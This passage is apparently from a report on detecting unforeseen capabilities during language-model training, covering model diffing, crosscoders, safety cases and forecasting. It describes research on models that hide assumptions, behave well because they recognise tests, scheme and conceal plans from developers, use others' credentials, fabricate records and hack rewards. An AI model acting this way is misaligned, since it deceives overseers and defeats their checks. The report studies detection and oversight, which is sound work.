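For step 2, the training log will show whether the learning rate, data mixture or batch size changed near step 70,000. If several changed at once, as happened with the Tamil model Agaram, the log can't separate their effects. Branched runs, which continue training from a saved checkpoint with an altered recipe, can separate them. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight branches. If each branch lasts 1,000 steps and the full run lasts 143,000, the eight branches add about 6% to the compute.

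Developers can also keep the training setup fixed and change only the random seed, which sets the order of the data. According to Barez and colleagues, branching a run across many seeds helps distinguish properties of the setup from accidents of a single run. If the alarm recurs in most branches, the setup makes the change likely. If the alarm occurs only with the original order, investigators should look at the batches just before it.

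A branch can mislead if it starts too late. Barez and colleagues cite research in which degraded data caused permanent deficits early in training but not later. Similarly, a branch that starts at step 69,000 can't undo what the network learned at step 5,000. The alarm might then recur in every branch even though much earlier data caused it.

### Which examples changed?

Investigators can start by reading the examples in the monitoring set whose loss changed most. If several skills changed together, POLCA's groups may help separate them. Suppose most of the improvement is in interviews, letters and exam transcripts, where the right continuation depends on who is asking the question.

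Losses measure how well a model predicts existing text, not what it writes. Model diffing means comparing two versions of a model to find what changed. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did this by comparing what the two versions write. They gave both versions the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations, and another language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis about how the versions differ.

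A language-model judge then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the predicted model shows the behaviour more strongly.

The method found that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. The method also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Kempf and colleagues also compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found an undocumented increase in the share of answers with tables, from 0.7% to 13.9%.

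The method failed on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. It detected real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers, but not the assumption. A rival method based on sparse autoencoders missed it too. Few of the prompts could have revealed the assumption, and the answers never stated it explicitly. Kempf and colleagues say that neither method has been tested enough to serve as an audit on its own.

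Two neighbouring pretraining checkpoints would be harder to compare, because they differ less and neither reliably answers questions. Investigators would have to compare how the two continue a text. Starting from an alarm would help, because they could choose texts like those whose losses had changed, giving a rare behaviour more chances to appear.

### Which components changed?

The local learning coefficient of a whole network can't show where in the network a change took place. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced two narrower versions. The weight-refined coefficient disturbs only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and keeps the others fixed. The data-refined coefficient measures the rise in loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code. Together,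 they estimate how much information one head holds about one kind of text.

The researchers plotted each attention head's weight-refined coefficient over training in the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the curves into groups that matched the heads' functions, which the researchers had worked out separately.

Wang and colleagues give a good small-scale example of going from a measurement to a hypothesis and then to a test. Two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. They predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then removed each head to see which predictions suffered most. For this head, those tended to involve punctuation and special characters, as expected.

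The method has the same weaknesses as the original coefficient, and Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates more than their values. In later measurements of individual components of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, much of the signal came from a trend shared by the whole network. The method also takes a lot of compute. One estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took about 3.5 hours on one GPU. If each of that model's 1,024 heads took as long, measuring them all at two checkpoints would take about 7,200 GPU hours, or three days on 100 GPUs. Investigators could save time by measuring whole layers first.

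A single alarm may need more than one explanation, because several changes can occur at once. Barez and colleagues report that different kinds of attention heads can specialise in the same training window.

Comparing individual neurons can also help interpret a flagged boundary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They studied models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and hidden biases acquired through subliminal learning, and the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The method doesn't need a trained dictionary of features, so it avoids the errors one can introduce. They also found that fine-tuning reuses what neurons already did after pretraining, which is more evidence that new behaviour may need little new structure.

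### Old features that look new

A crosscoder is a network that describes two models with one shared dictionary of features. For each input, it works out how active each feature is, and then rebuilds both models' activations from the same list of active features:

old activations ≈ *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂ + …

new activations ≈ *f*₁*b*₁ + *f*₂*b*₂ + …

Here *f* is a feature's activity, and *a* and *b* are the vectors that represent it in the old and new models. If *a* is zero and *b* isn't, the feature appears to exist only in the new model. A list of such features would be very useful to an investigator with two checkpoints.

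The standard training method creates many false entries. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) explain that the method penalises the lengths of the vectors, which can shrink a weak feature to nothing. Suppose a feature contributes an amount *c* to a model's activations, and training chooses the vector's length *d* to minimise (*c* − *d*)² + 0.4*d*. The best length is *c* − 0.2, or zero if *c* is below 0.2. A feature with a strength of 0.15 in the old model and 1 in the new one gets lengths of 0 and 0.8, so it looks entirely new although it has only grown stronger. The crosscoder can also represent an old feature through a combination of other features, which makes it seem missing from the old model.

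Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as existing only in the chat version, but one or both problems affected most of them. A crosscoder that kept only the most active features in each batch largely avoided these problems. Its chat-only features included ones for false information, personal questions and several reasons for refusing a request.

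To detect false entries, Minder and colleagues measured how much of the supposedly new vector was present in the old model's activations when the feature was active, and divided this by the same measurement for the new model. A ratio near 0 suggests the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 suggests both models have it equally.

This check can still fail if a feature has rotated, so that the model represents the same concept along a different direction. A feature that rotated by 60 degrees but kept its strength would give a ratio of about 0.5 (the cosine of 60 degrees). At 90 degrees, the ratio would be about 0 and the old feature would look new. Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary methods, even the improved crosscoder, can't currently tell a rotated feature from one that training introduced. They recommend treating every supposedly new feature as a hypothesis.

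Another check is whether a simple linear formula can predict the "new" feature's activity from the old checkpoint's activations. If it can, the old checkpoint already contained the information. The model may still have started using it in a new way, and only an experiment can show whether it has.

### When everything changes together

A related mistake is to track one concept, see it change sharply and conclude that the model has just learned something about it. Researchers tracked seven kinds of harm, including violence, financial crime and hate speech, across 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each kind, they computed a direction from the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

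The average activations for all seven kinds of harm changed most at the same points in training, and so did the average for harmless prompts. It is more likely that the model was reorganising how it represented text in general than learning about a particular harm, though somebody who tracked only violence might have thought it was learning about violence. The directions changed most between the base model and the first fine-tuned version, again for every kind of harm. The evidence comes from one layer of one model, and the checkpoints were unevenly spaced, which can exaggerate some jumps.

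The directions also separated harmful prompts from harmless ones very well at the start of training, before the network had learned anything, because the two sets differed in wording and sentence structure. With harmless prompts that closely matched the harmful ones in both respects, performance at the start fell to about chance. A probe that works well at a flagged checkpoint is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned the concept.

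Investigators can guard against both mistakes by tracking unrelated, harmless concepts as controls. They could also fit one general transformation from the old checkpoint's activations to the new one's and look for features it fails to explain. The Olmo researchers left open whether a single transformation would account for most of the changes they saw.

### Turning a change into a hypothesis

A list of altered heads and features isn't enough to tell what the model now does. Natural language autoencoders may help. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One learns to turn an activation vector into a short text, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from that text alone. The text therefore has to carry information about the vector, although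 training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that it helped trace unprompted answers in Russian to malformed fine-tuning data. This is encouraging because few people would think to test for that behavior. But the auditors started with a visible symptom, whereas an alarm indicates only when something changed during training.

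The tool also found signs that Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. These signs appeared more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations. They also appeared about 4% of the time in the control conversations from ordinary use, so a single description is weak evidence.

Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into tools like this, which translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that this approach is proving tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team changed its focus partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from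 the outside. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

The developmental interpretability agenda aimed to explain each transition's place in the network, but for now people investigating an alarm will probably have to work with partial descriptions.

Open-ended testing can suggest hypotheses too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes AI agents that alter a task and its environment, observe how a model responds, and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacements for lost records. Once a model can use tools, investigators could run the same agent on checkpoints from before and after a boundary and compare the results.

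### Testing the hypothesis

A useful hypothesis predicts something that investigators have not yet seen, because behaviour in training often fits several explanations. In maze experiments, agents trained to reach red diamonds often went for red objects in new mazes, while agents trained to reach blue crosses often went for objects shaped like crosses. Investigators could not tell from training whether the agents were following colour or shape, but they could test this by giving them a choice between new objects. In the imagined case, investigators might hypothesise that the model has learned to adapt its answers to whoever is asking. If so, it should answer a teacher and a friend differently after the boundary, but not before it.

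Investigators can also intervene in the network. Removing a component shows whether the model needs it at that checkpoint, but not whether the component's formation produced the behaviour. Olsson and colleagues tested the latter for induction heads by building the previous-token head's contribution into the network's design. Barez and colleagues report that, with this change, one-layer models learned to make better use of a longer context, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned to do so earlier.

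Investigators could run a similar test at a flagged boundary by branching the training run. In one branch, they would freeze the suspected component just before the alarm, continue training and see whether the behaviour still appears. They would need a second branch with an unrelated component frozen as a control, because freezing any component might slow learning.

Adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations takes relatively little compute. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but that the rate of such behaviour rose to roughly 8% when researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested. This supports the hypothesis that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. However, Barez and colleagues caution that such an intervention can affect several features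 at once, so a change in behaviour doesn't fully explain the mechanism.

OpenAI already tracks signs of misalignment across the steps of reinforcement learning and uses the results to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. But those signs come from monitors for misbehaviour, so investigators start with some idea of what is wrong.

### Would investigators recognise an unforeseen danger?

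Skill-agnostic monitoring doesn't need a list of dangers to raise an alarm, but investigators may still use one to decide whether the alarm matters. If they do, they could find an unforeseen danger, describe it accurately and dismiss it because it isn't on the list. This problem, the circularity objection, threatens the main advantage of the approach.

In the imagined case, investigators might correctly conclude that the model adapts its answers to the person asking. They would probably stop investigating, because this looks like an ordinary social skill. Yet the same skill could later help the model behave differently for testers than for users. The previous-token heads in Hoogland and colleagues' model are a harmless example of this problem. Someone who examined them as they formed would have seen that they attend to the previous token, but might not have guessed that they would become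 half of a copying mechanism.

Automated tools can have the same weakness. Barez and colleagues describe a method that sorts changes between checkpoints during training on human feedback into four types. One type is reward hacking, in which the model's score rises while the real quality of its answers falls. A new kind of failure would not have its own category among the four.

Investigating a flagged boundary is arguably a narrower task than searching the whole model, because investigators only have to ask what the model can do now that it couldn't do 1,000 steps ago. They can answer that without a list of dangers. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment gives this some support, because the "toxic persona" was among the 100 features whose activity rose most, and a person can read 100 descriptions in an afternoon. But the model in that work had undergone only brief, narrow fine-tuning. Even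 for a model with 2 billion parameters, the standard crosscoder produced more than 3,000 supposedly new features, most of them misleading.

The reply is convincing about finding a change but much less convincing about recognising its importance. A shorter list gives investigators more time for each item, but they still have to imagine what the new ability could lead to. It would help if they could record a change as unexplained, rather than as harmless or dangerous, and reopen the case if a later alarm involves the same components.

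Developers could measure how well investigators recognise unlisted dangers by planting an unusual behaviour in a test run and hiding its boundary among ordinary boundaries. A similar test of automated tools used a Gemma model that assumed its user was a woman. Both of the automated methods found real differences between the models being compared, but neither found that assumption.

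## How much weight could the monitor bear in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain formally introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. A developer could cite a training monitor's record in a safety case, but the record's value depends on which claim it has to support.

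### How a safety case fits together

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) names four components of a safety case: an argument, the evidence for it, an objective and a scope. The objective must be that the system is safe enough, so showing that the developer followed a standard or used the best available tests does not meet it. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how this works for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They split it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test. One such claim might be that the model can't help a technical novice find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Hacking exercises serve as a proxy for that ability, and the evidence is how well the model, or a person using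 it, does on them.

Each step relies on an assumption. Splitting a claim into parts works only if the parts cover everything, and substituting one thing for another works only if they are similar enough. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a reason a step might fail. For example, the testers might not have given the model the tools a real attacker would use.

Unforeseen dangers can defeat any claim that depends on a complete list of dangers. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be unable to foresee and test for new forms of cyberattack. Their template relies instead on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case, and the developer's ability to respond to new risks. A training monitor might provide some evidence before release.

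The monitor would also partly address a criticism from Feakins and colleagues, who say that AI safety cases rely too heavily on tests at deployment. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because planes don't crash when tested. A training record is evidence from development, but it shows only what happened, not that anyone designed the model to be safe.

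### Three possible roles

The least demanding use of the monitor is to schedule costly tests. Suppose a training run lasts 140,000 steps and the developer tests the model every 10,000 steps, or 14 times. If a dangerous ability appears at a random moment and then persists, the next test comes 5,000 steps later on average. Suppose the developer can run seven more tests. Spacing all 21 evenly would cut the average delay to about 3,300 steps. Running the extra seven only when the monitor raises an alarm would cut it to about 5,000 × (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of dangerous changes that the monitor flags promptly within its first seven alarms. Saving the extra tests for alarms therefore gives the shorter average delay if *s* is more than about one third.

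A developer could check this on known capabilities, without showing that the monitor catches nearly everything. The false-alarm rate matters because a monitor that uses up its seven tests on harmless loss spikes would do worse than a fixed schedule. The circularity objection applies here too, because an unforeseen dangerous capability could set off the alarm and the usual tests could still miss it.

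A more demanding role for the monitor is to support the claim that the developer tested the right checkpoints. A developer can avoid part of this problem by releasing exactly the version it tested. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that xAI did this. But slow tests may have to start on an earlier checkpoint, which then stands in for the released model. If the monitor raised no alarm between the two checkpoints, that would be some evidence that the earlier results still apply.

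For this role, the developer would have to show that the monitor can detect the smallest changes that matter, given the kind of training done between the two checkpoints. The developer would also have to fix the threshold beforehand, so that it couldn't raise the threshold later to remove an inconvenient alarm. An unexplained alarm would become an open defeater. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which works through an example safety case, treats an open defeater as a sign that more evidence is needed, not as proof that the case will fail. The developer could rerun the relevant tests on the later checkpoint, so false alarms would mainly mean extra testing.

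The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence of safety if the monitor and the tests fail independently. If the tests miss 10% of dangerous models and the monitor misses 80%, together they would miss 8% if they failed independently, and up to 10% if the monitor failed on the same models as the tests. The example safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* has a similar weakness because two of its claims rest on the same testing method.

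The monitor's most demanding role would be as the only evidence that the model learned nothing dangerous. Suppose the chance of a hidden danger is 5% before anyone looks at the monitor, and the developer wants the absence of an alarm to reduce it to 0.1%. The monitor would have to detect about 98% of dangers. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer could implant 149 dangers, and the monitor would have to detect all of them. The implanted dangers would also have to resemble dangers that nobody has thought of. The developer would also have to explain every alarm, so false alarms would have to be rare enough for investigators to resolve them all.

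No existing monitor comes close to this standard, and even a perfect training monitor would miss dangers that arise after training. A safety case with several layers can tolerate more doubt. In the example safety case, many defeaters would invalidate the argument that the model is incapable of harm, but they matter less because the case also relies on controls that limit what the model can do.

High confidence is hard to reach even with good evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a small part of a cyber safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. Being 95% confident in the overall claim required about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might ease this requirement, which is the best reason to include a monitor as supporting evidence.

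### When developers test now

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must run light tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, and must describe and justify those points. The Code's examples include elapsed time, the amount of training compute, the stage of development, and changes in what the model has access to. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. The light tests can lead to a fuller assessment, which is compulsory before release whatever their results.

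The Code's list of trigger points is only illustrative, so a company could presumably include a change in a training statistic as a trigger point, though nothing in the Code suggests this.

The Code also requires open-ended testing, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This is the closest it comes to requiring a search for unforeseen dangers. But companies do this testing as part of analysing each risk they have already identified, so testers could comply by looking only for surprises within known categories. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a safety framework based on the Code that includes trigger points throughout development and open-ended testing.

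Some developers already test unfinished models in detail. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine pretraining checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model on real software problems. Models at this stage don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave each one the beginning of another model's work and let it continue. The share of problems solved on a single attempt rose from 10.15% at the end of the second training stage to 27.30% at the end of the third.

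The researchers, some of whom work at the Chinese company Tencent, were studying useful skills, but the same approach could track a dangerous one. The third stage introduced longer texts and records of agents at work, so a developer would have known in advance to test then. An alarm would have added little unless it showed when during that stage the skill developed.

No developer seems to have reported using skill-agnostic training signals to decide when to test for dangers, or as evidence in a safety case. Engineers watch general statistics such as the loss, but mainly to keep training stable. OpenAI's published monitoring of reinforcement learning is targeted at specific problems.

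### What targeted forecasts can do

If developers can name a danger, they may be able to forecast it instead of waiting for an alarm. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a way to forecast when models will gain a skill that small models lack. Researchers fine-tune many small models on the task, using different amounts of data. For each amount, they plot performance against pretraining loss and fit a line that stays flat up to a certain point and then rises. More fine-tuning data moves this point towards weaker models. The researchers fit a curve, which they call an "emergence law", to this shift. They then extend the curve to very small amounts of data to predict when a model will show the skill from only a few examples in its prompt.

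Other forecasts concern reward hacking, which may not show up in the usual training curves. Developers typically track the reward and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of a reference model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites experiments in which answer quality began to fall while the reward kept rising, and neither curve showed a problem.

More informative statistics may help. Barez and colleagues describe a forecast of reward hacking based on the reward model's uncertainty, the diversity of the model's outputs, and how far its behaviour has drifted. The forecast's AUROC was 82%, but that alone doesn't determine how many false alarms a particular threshold would produce. The inputs are fairly general, but the forecast is targeted because researchers fitted it to predict a named failure.

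A more direct approach is to check what the reward depends on. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's answers during training, either by changing only their format or by damaging their meaning. If the score changes more with the format than with the meaning, the model may be improving its score without improving its answers.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, forecast reward hacking before a training run starts. Their simulator gives each programming problem three probabilities: that the model solves it correctly, that it cheats, and that it does something else. At each simulated step, it samples some attempts and updates the probabilities. In simplified form, the update is

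new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

where α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and β adds new ones. Both depend on the sampled attempts, so cheating on one problem can make cheating on others more likely.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then used it to predict the step at which at least half of the attempts by a model with 4 billion parameters would involve cheating, under each of eight training recipes. The predicted median was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of the same recipe. They also used the simulator to choose an order of problems that let the model train for 96.6% longer before cheating took over.

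The simulator can forecast only cheating that a detector already recognises, on problems from the same collection. The experiments covered just two loopholes. A new way of cheating would be counted as "something else" or even "correct" unless somebody noticed it.

| Method | Main cost | Access needed | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-agnostic statistics | Interpreting alarms | Frequent measurements during the run | Large or sudden changes of any kind |
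| Scheduled tests, as in Qin and colleagues | Running many tasks at each checkpoint | Saved checkpoints | Progress on chosen tasks |
| Emergence law | Many fine-tuning runs | Small models and data for the task | When a named skill will appear |
| Reward-hacking diagnostics | Labelled examples of past failures | Training statistics and the reward model | Signs that reward hacking is coming |
| Simulator of Deng and colleagues | A few small training runs | Records of attempts and a cheating detector | When a known kind of cheating will dominate |

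### Letting outsiders examine the training run

Some safety researchers want independent assessors to examine the training run as well as the finished model. Their main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developers. Early in reinforcement learning, such a model might write out its plans or misbehave where people can see it. Later training could make it more cautious, and pressure to keep its reasoning short could remove the written evidence. Assessors might therefore find signs of scheming in an intermediate checkpoint that the final model conceals.

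The proposal has three levels of access:

- **Checkpoints.** Assessors test intermediate versions of the model. The developer can run the tests for them, but direct access would let them follow up on surprising results.
- **Training data.** Assessors inspect the fine-tuning examples, the reinforcement learning tasks and the model's attempts at them. This could show whether training actually rewarded scheming.
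- **Decisions.** The developer shares a log of the problems it noticed and how it responded. Each fix may be reasonable, but repeated fixes could teach a model to hide the symptoms of a problem that is still there.

Developers would have good reason to worry about their secrets. Training data are valuable mainly in bulk, so assessors could work on the developer's computers, with limits on how much data they can take away. An important detail of an algorithm may fit in one sentence, in which case the main protection is a confidentiality agreement. The proposal's supporters suggest starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

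This is far more access than outsiders usually get. According to the Future of Life Institute, the most xAI had given external testers was access through an interface to a base model or a version without safety training. Under the European Commission's Code, independent evaluators get access after a model's release to its most capable version, that version's written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards, but the Code doesn't mention earlier checkpoints.

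The proposal relies mostly on targeted tests, but skill-agnostic monitoring could help assessors decide which part of a run to inspect. A log of losses would also reveal much less than the training data, although it could still reveal parts of the training recipe.

Much of the evidence for skill-agnostic monitors comes from pretraining small models, but the proposal's supporters think scheming is most likely to arise in reinforcement learning. If it arose in pretraining instead, they would not expect anyone to detect it during training without major advances in interpretability. A skill-agnostic monitor would be most valuable in that case, but nobody has shown that it would work there.

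### How to test the monitor fairly

Barez and colleagues argue that early-warning signals need to predict events in advance before anyone can consider them reliable. A study designed to test this could have four steps:

1. One team trains 60 small language models. Twenty are ordinary models for calibration. Another 20 contain an implanted capability, and each has a matching blocked run with the same recipe and similar data, but without something the capability needs.
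2. The monitoring team sets its thresholds using only the ordinary runs, then lodges them with an outside body.
3. The team receives the measurements from the other 40 runs in random order, one checkpoint at a time. It doesn't know which runs contain an implant or what the implants are, and it can raise at most five alarms per run.
4. A separate team compares the alarms with the times at which the capabilities appeared.

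The scoring needs a strict definition of success. Suppose an alarm counts only if it falls within a window that covers 2% of the run and ends when the capability appears. Five alarms at random times would then succeed in about 10% of runs, or two of the 20. If the monitor succeeded in 15, that would be good evidence that it detects more than half of such implants, because a monitor that detected exactly half would succeed in 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

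An alarm in a blocked run isn't necessarily false, so the scorers should check how often alarms fall in the same window in the matching blocked run. The two runs must match closely, as the failure of Howe's label-free probe showed.

The implants should include hard cases. The test could use four runs for each of five types: a broad skill, a narrow piece of knowledge, a change in a tendency, a backdoor, and a gradually learned skill. Four runs are too few to measure sensitivity precisely. Even if the monitor missed all four backdoors, its true detection rate for them could be as high as 53%. But the results would show which cases deserve a larger study.

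A large developer could afford the compute. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 270 hours on one A100 GPU at typical efficiency, so 60 runs would take about 16,000 GPU hours. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU hours for their 325 reinforcement learning runs. It is harder to know whether success on small models would carry over to large ones, so the developer should repeat the test with a few harmless implants in a bigger run.

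### Where to spend the money

The case for better targeted tests is strong. They give results people can act on, and Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents suggest the tests could be much better.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a way to think about the gains. They place all dangers on one scale of severity and give each part of the scale a sensitivity, *r*, which reflects how well the tests cover it. If a model's true level of danger is *y* and the threshold for concern is *y**, the chance of detecting that it has crossed the threshold is

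1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*)

where the integral runs from *y** to *y*. If *r* is 2 and the model is one unit past the threshold, the chance is about 86%. Doubling *r* raises it to 98%, but doubling it again adds less than 2 percentage points. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between tests close to what current models can do and tests for more severe dangers.

The same model also supports skill-agnostic monitoring. Where nobody has written a test, *r* is zero, and better tests for other dangers don't help with one that isn't on the scale. As developers improve their tests for known dangers, looking for unknown ones should therefore become a better use of additional money. Developers could also spend that money on open-ended testing, which has the advantage of producing behaviour that people can examine directly.

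Recording general statistics is worthwhile even if the alarms are poor, because it takes little compute and investigators could use the record after an incident to find out when a model changed. The European Commission's Code warns that information about the causes of an incident may be lost or overwritten before a company learns of the incident. A sensible budget would spend most of the money on targeted and open-ended tests, and the rest on one good validation study and basic records of every large run. If the monitor did no better in that study than evenly spaced checks, developers could stop paying people to investigate its alarms but keep the records.
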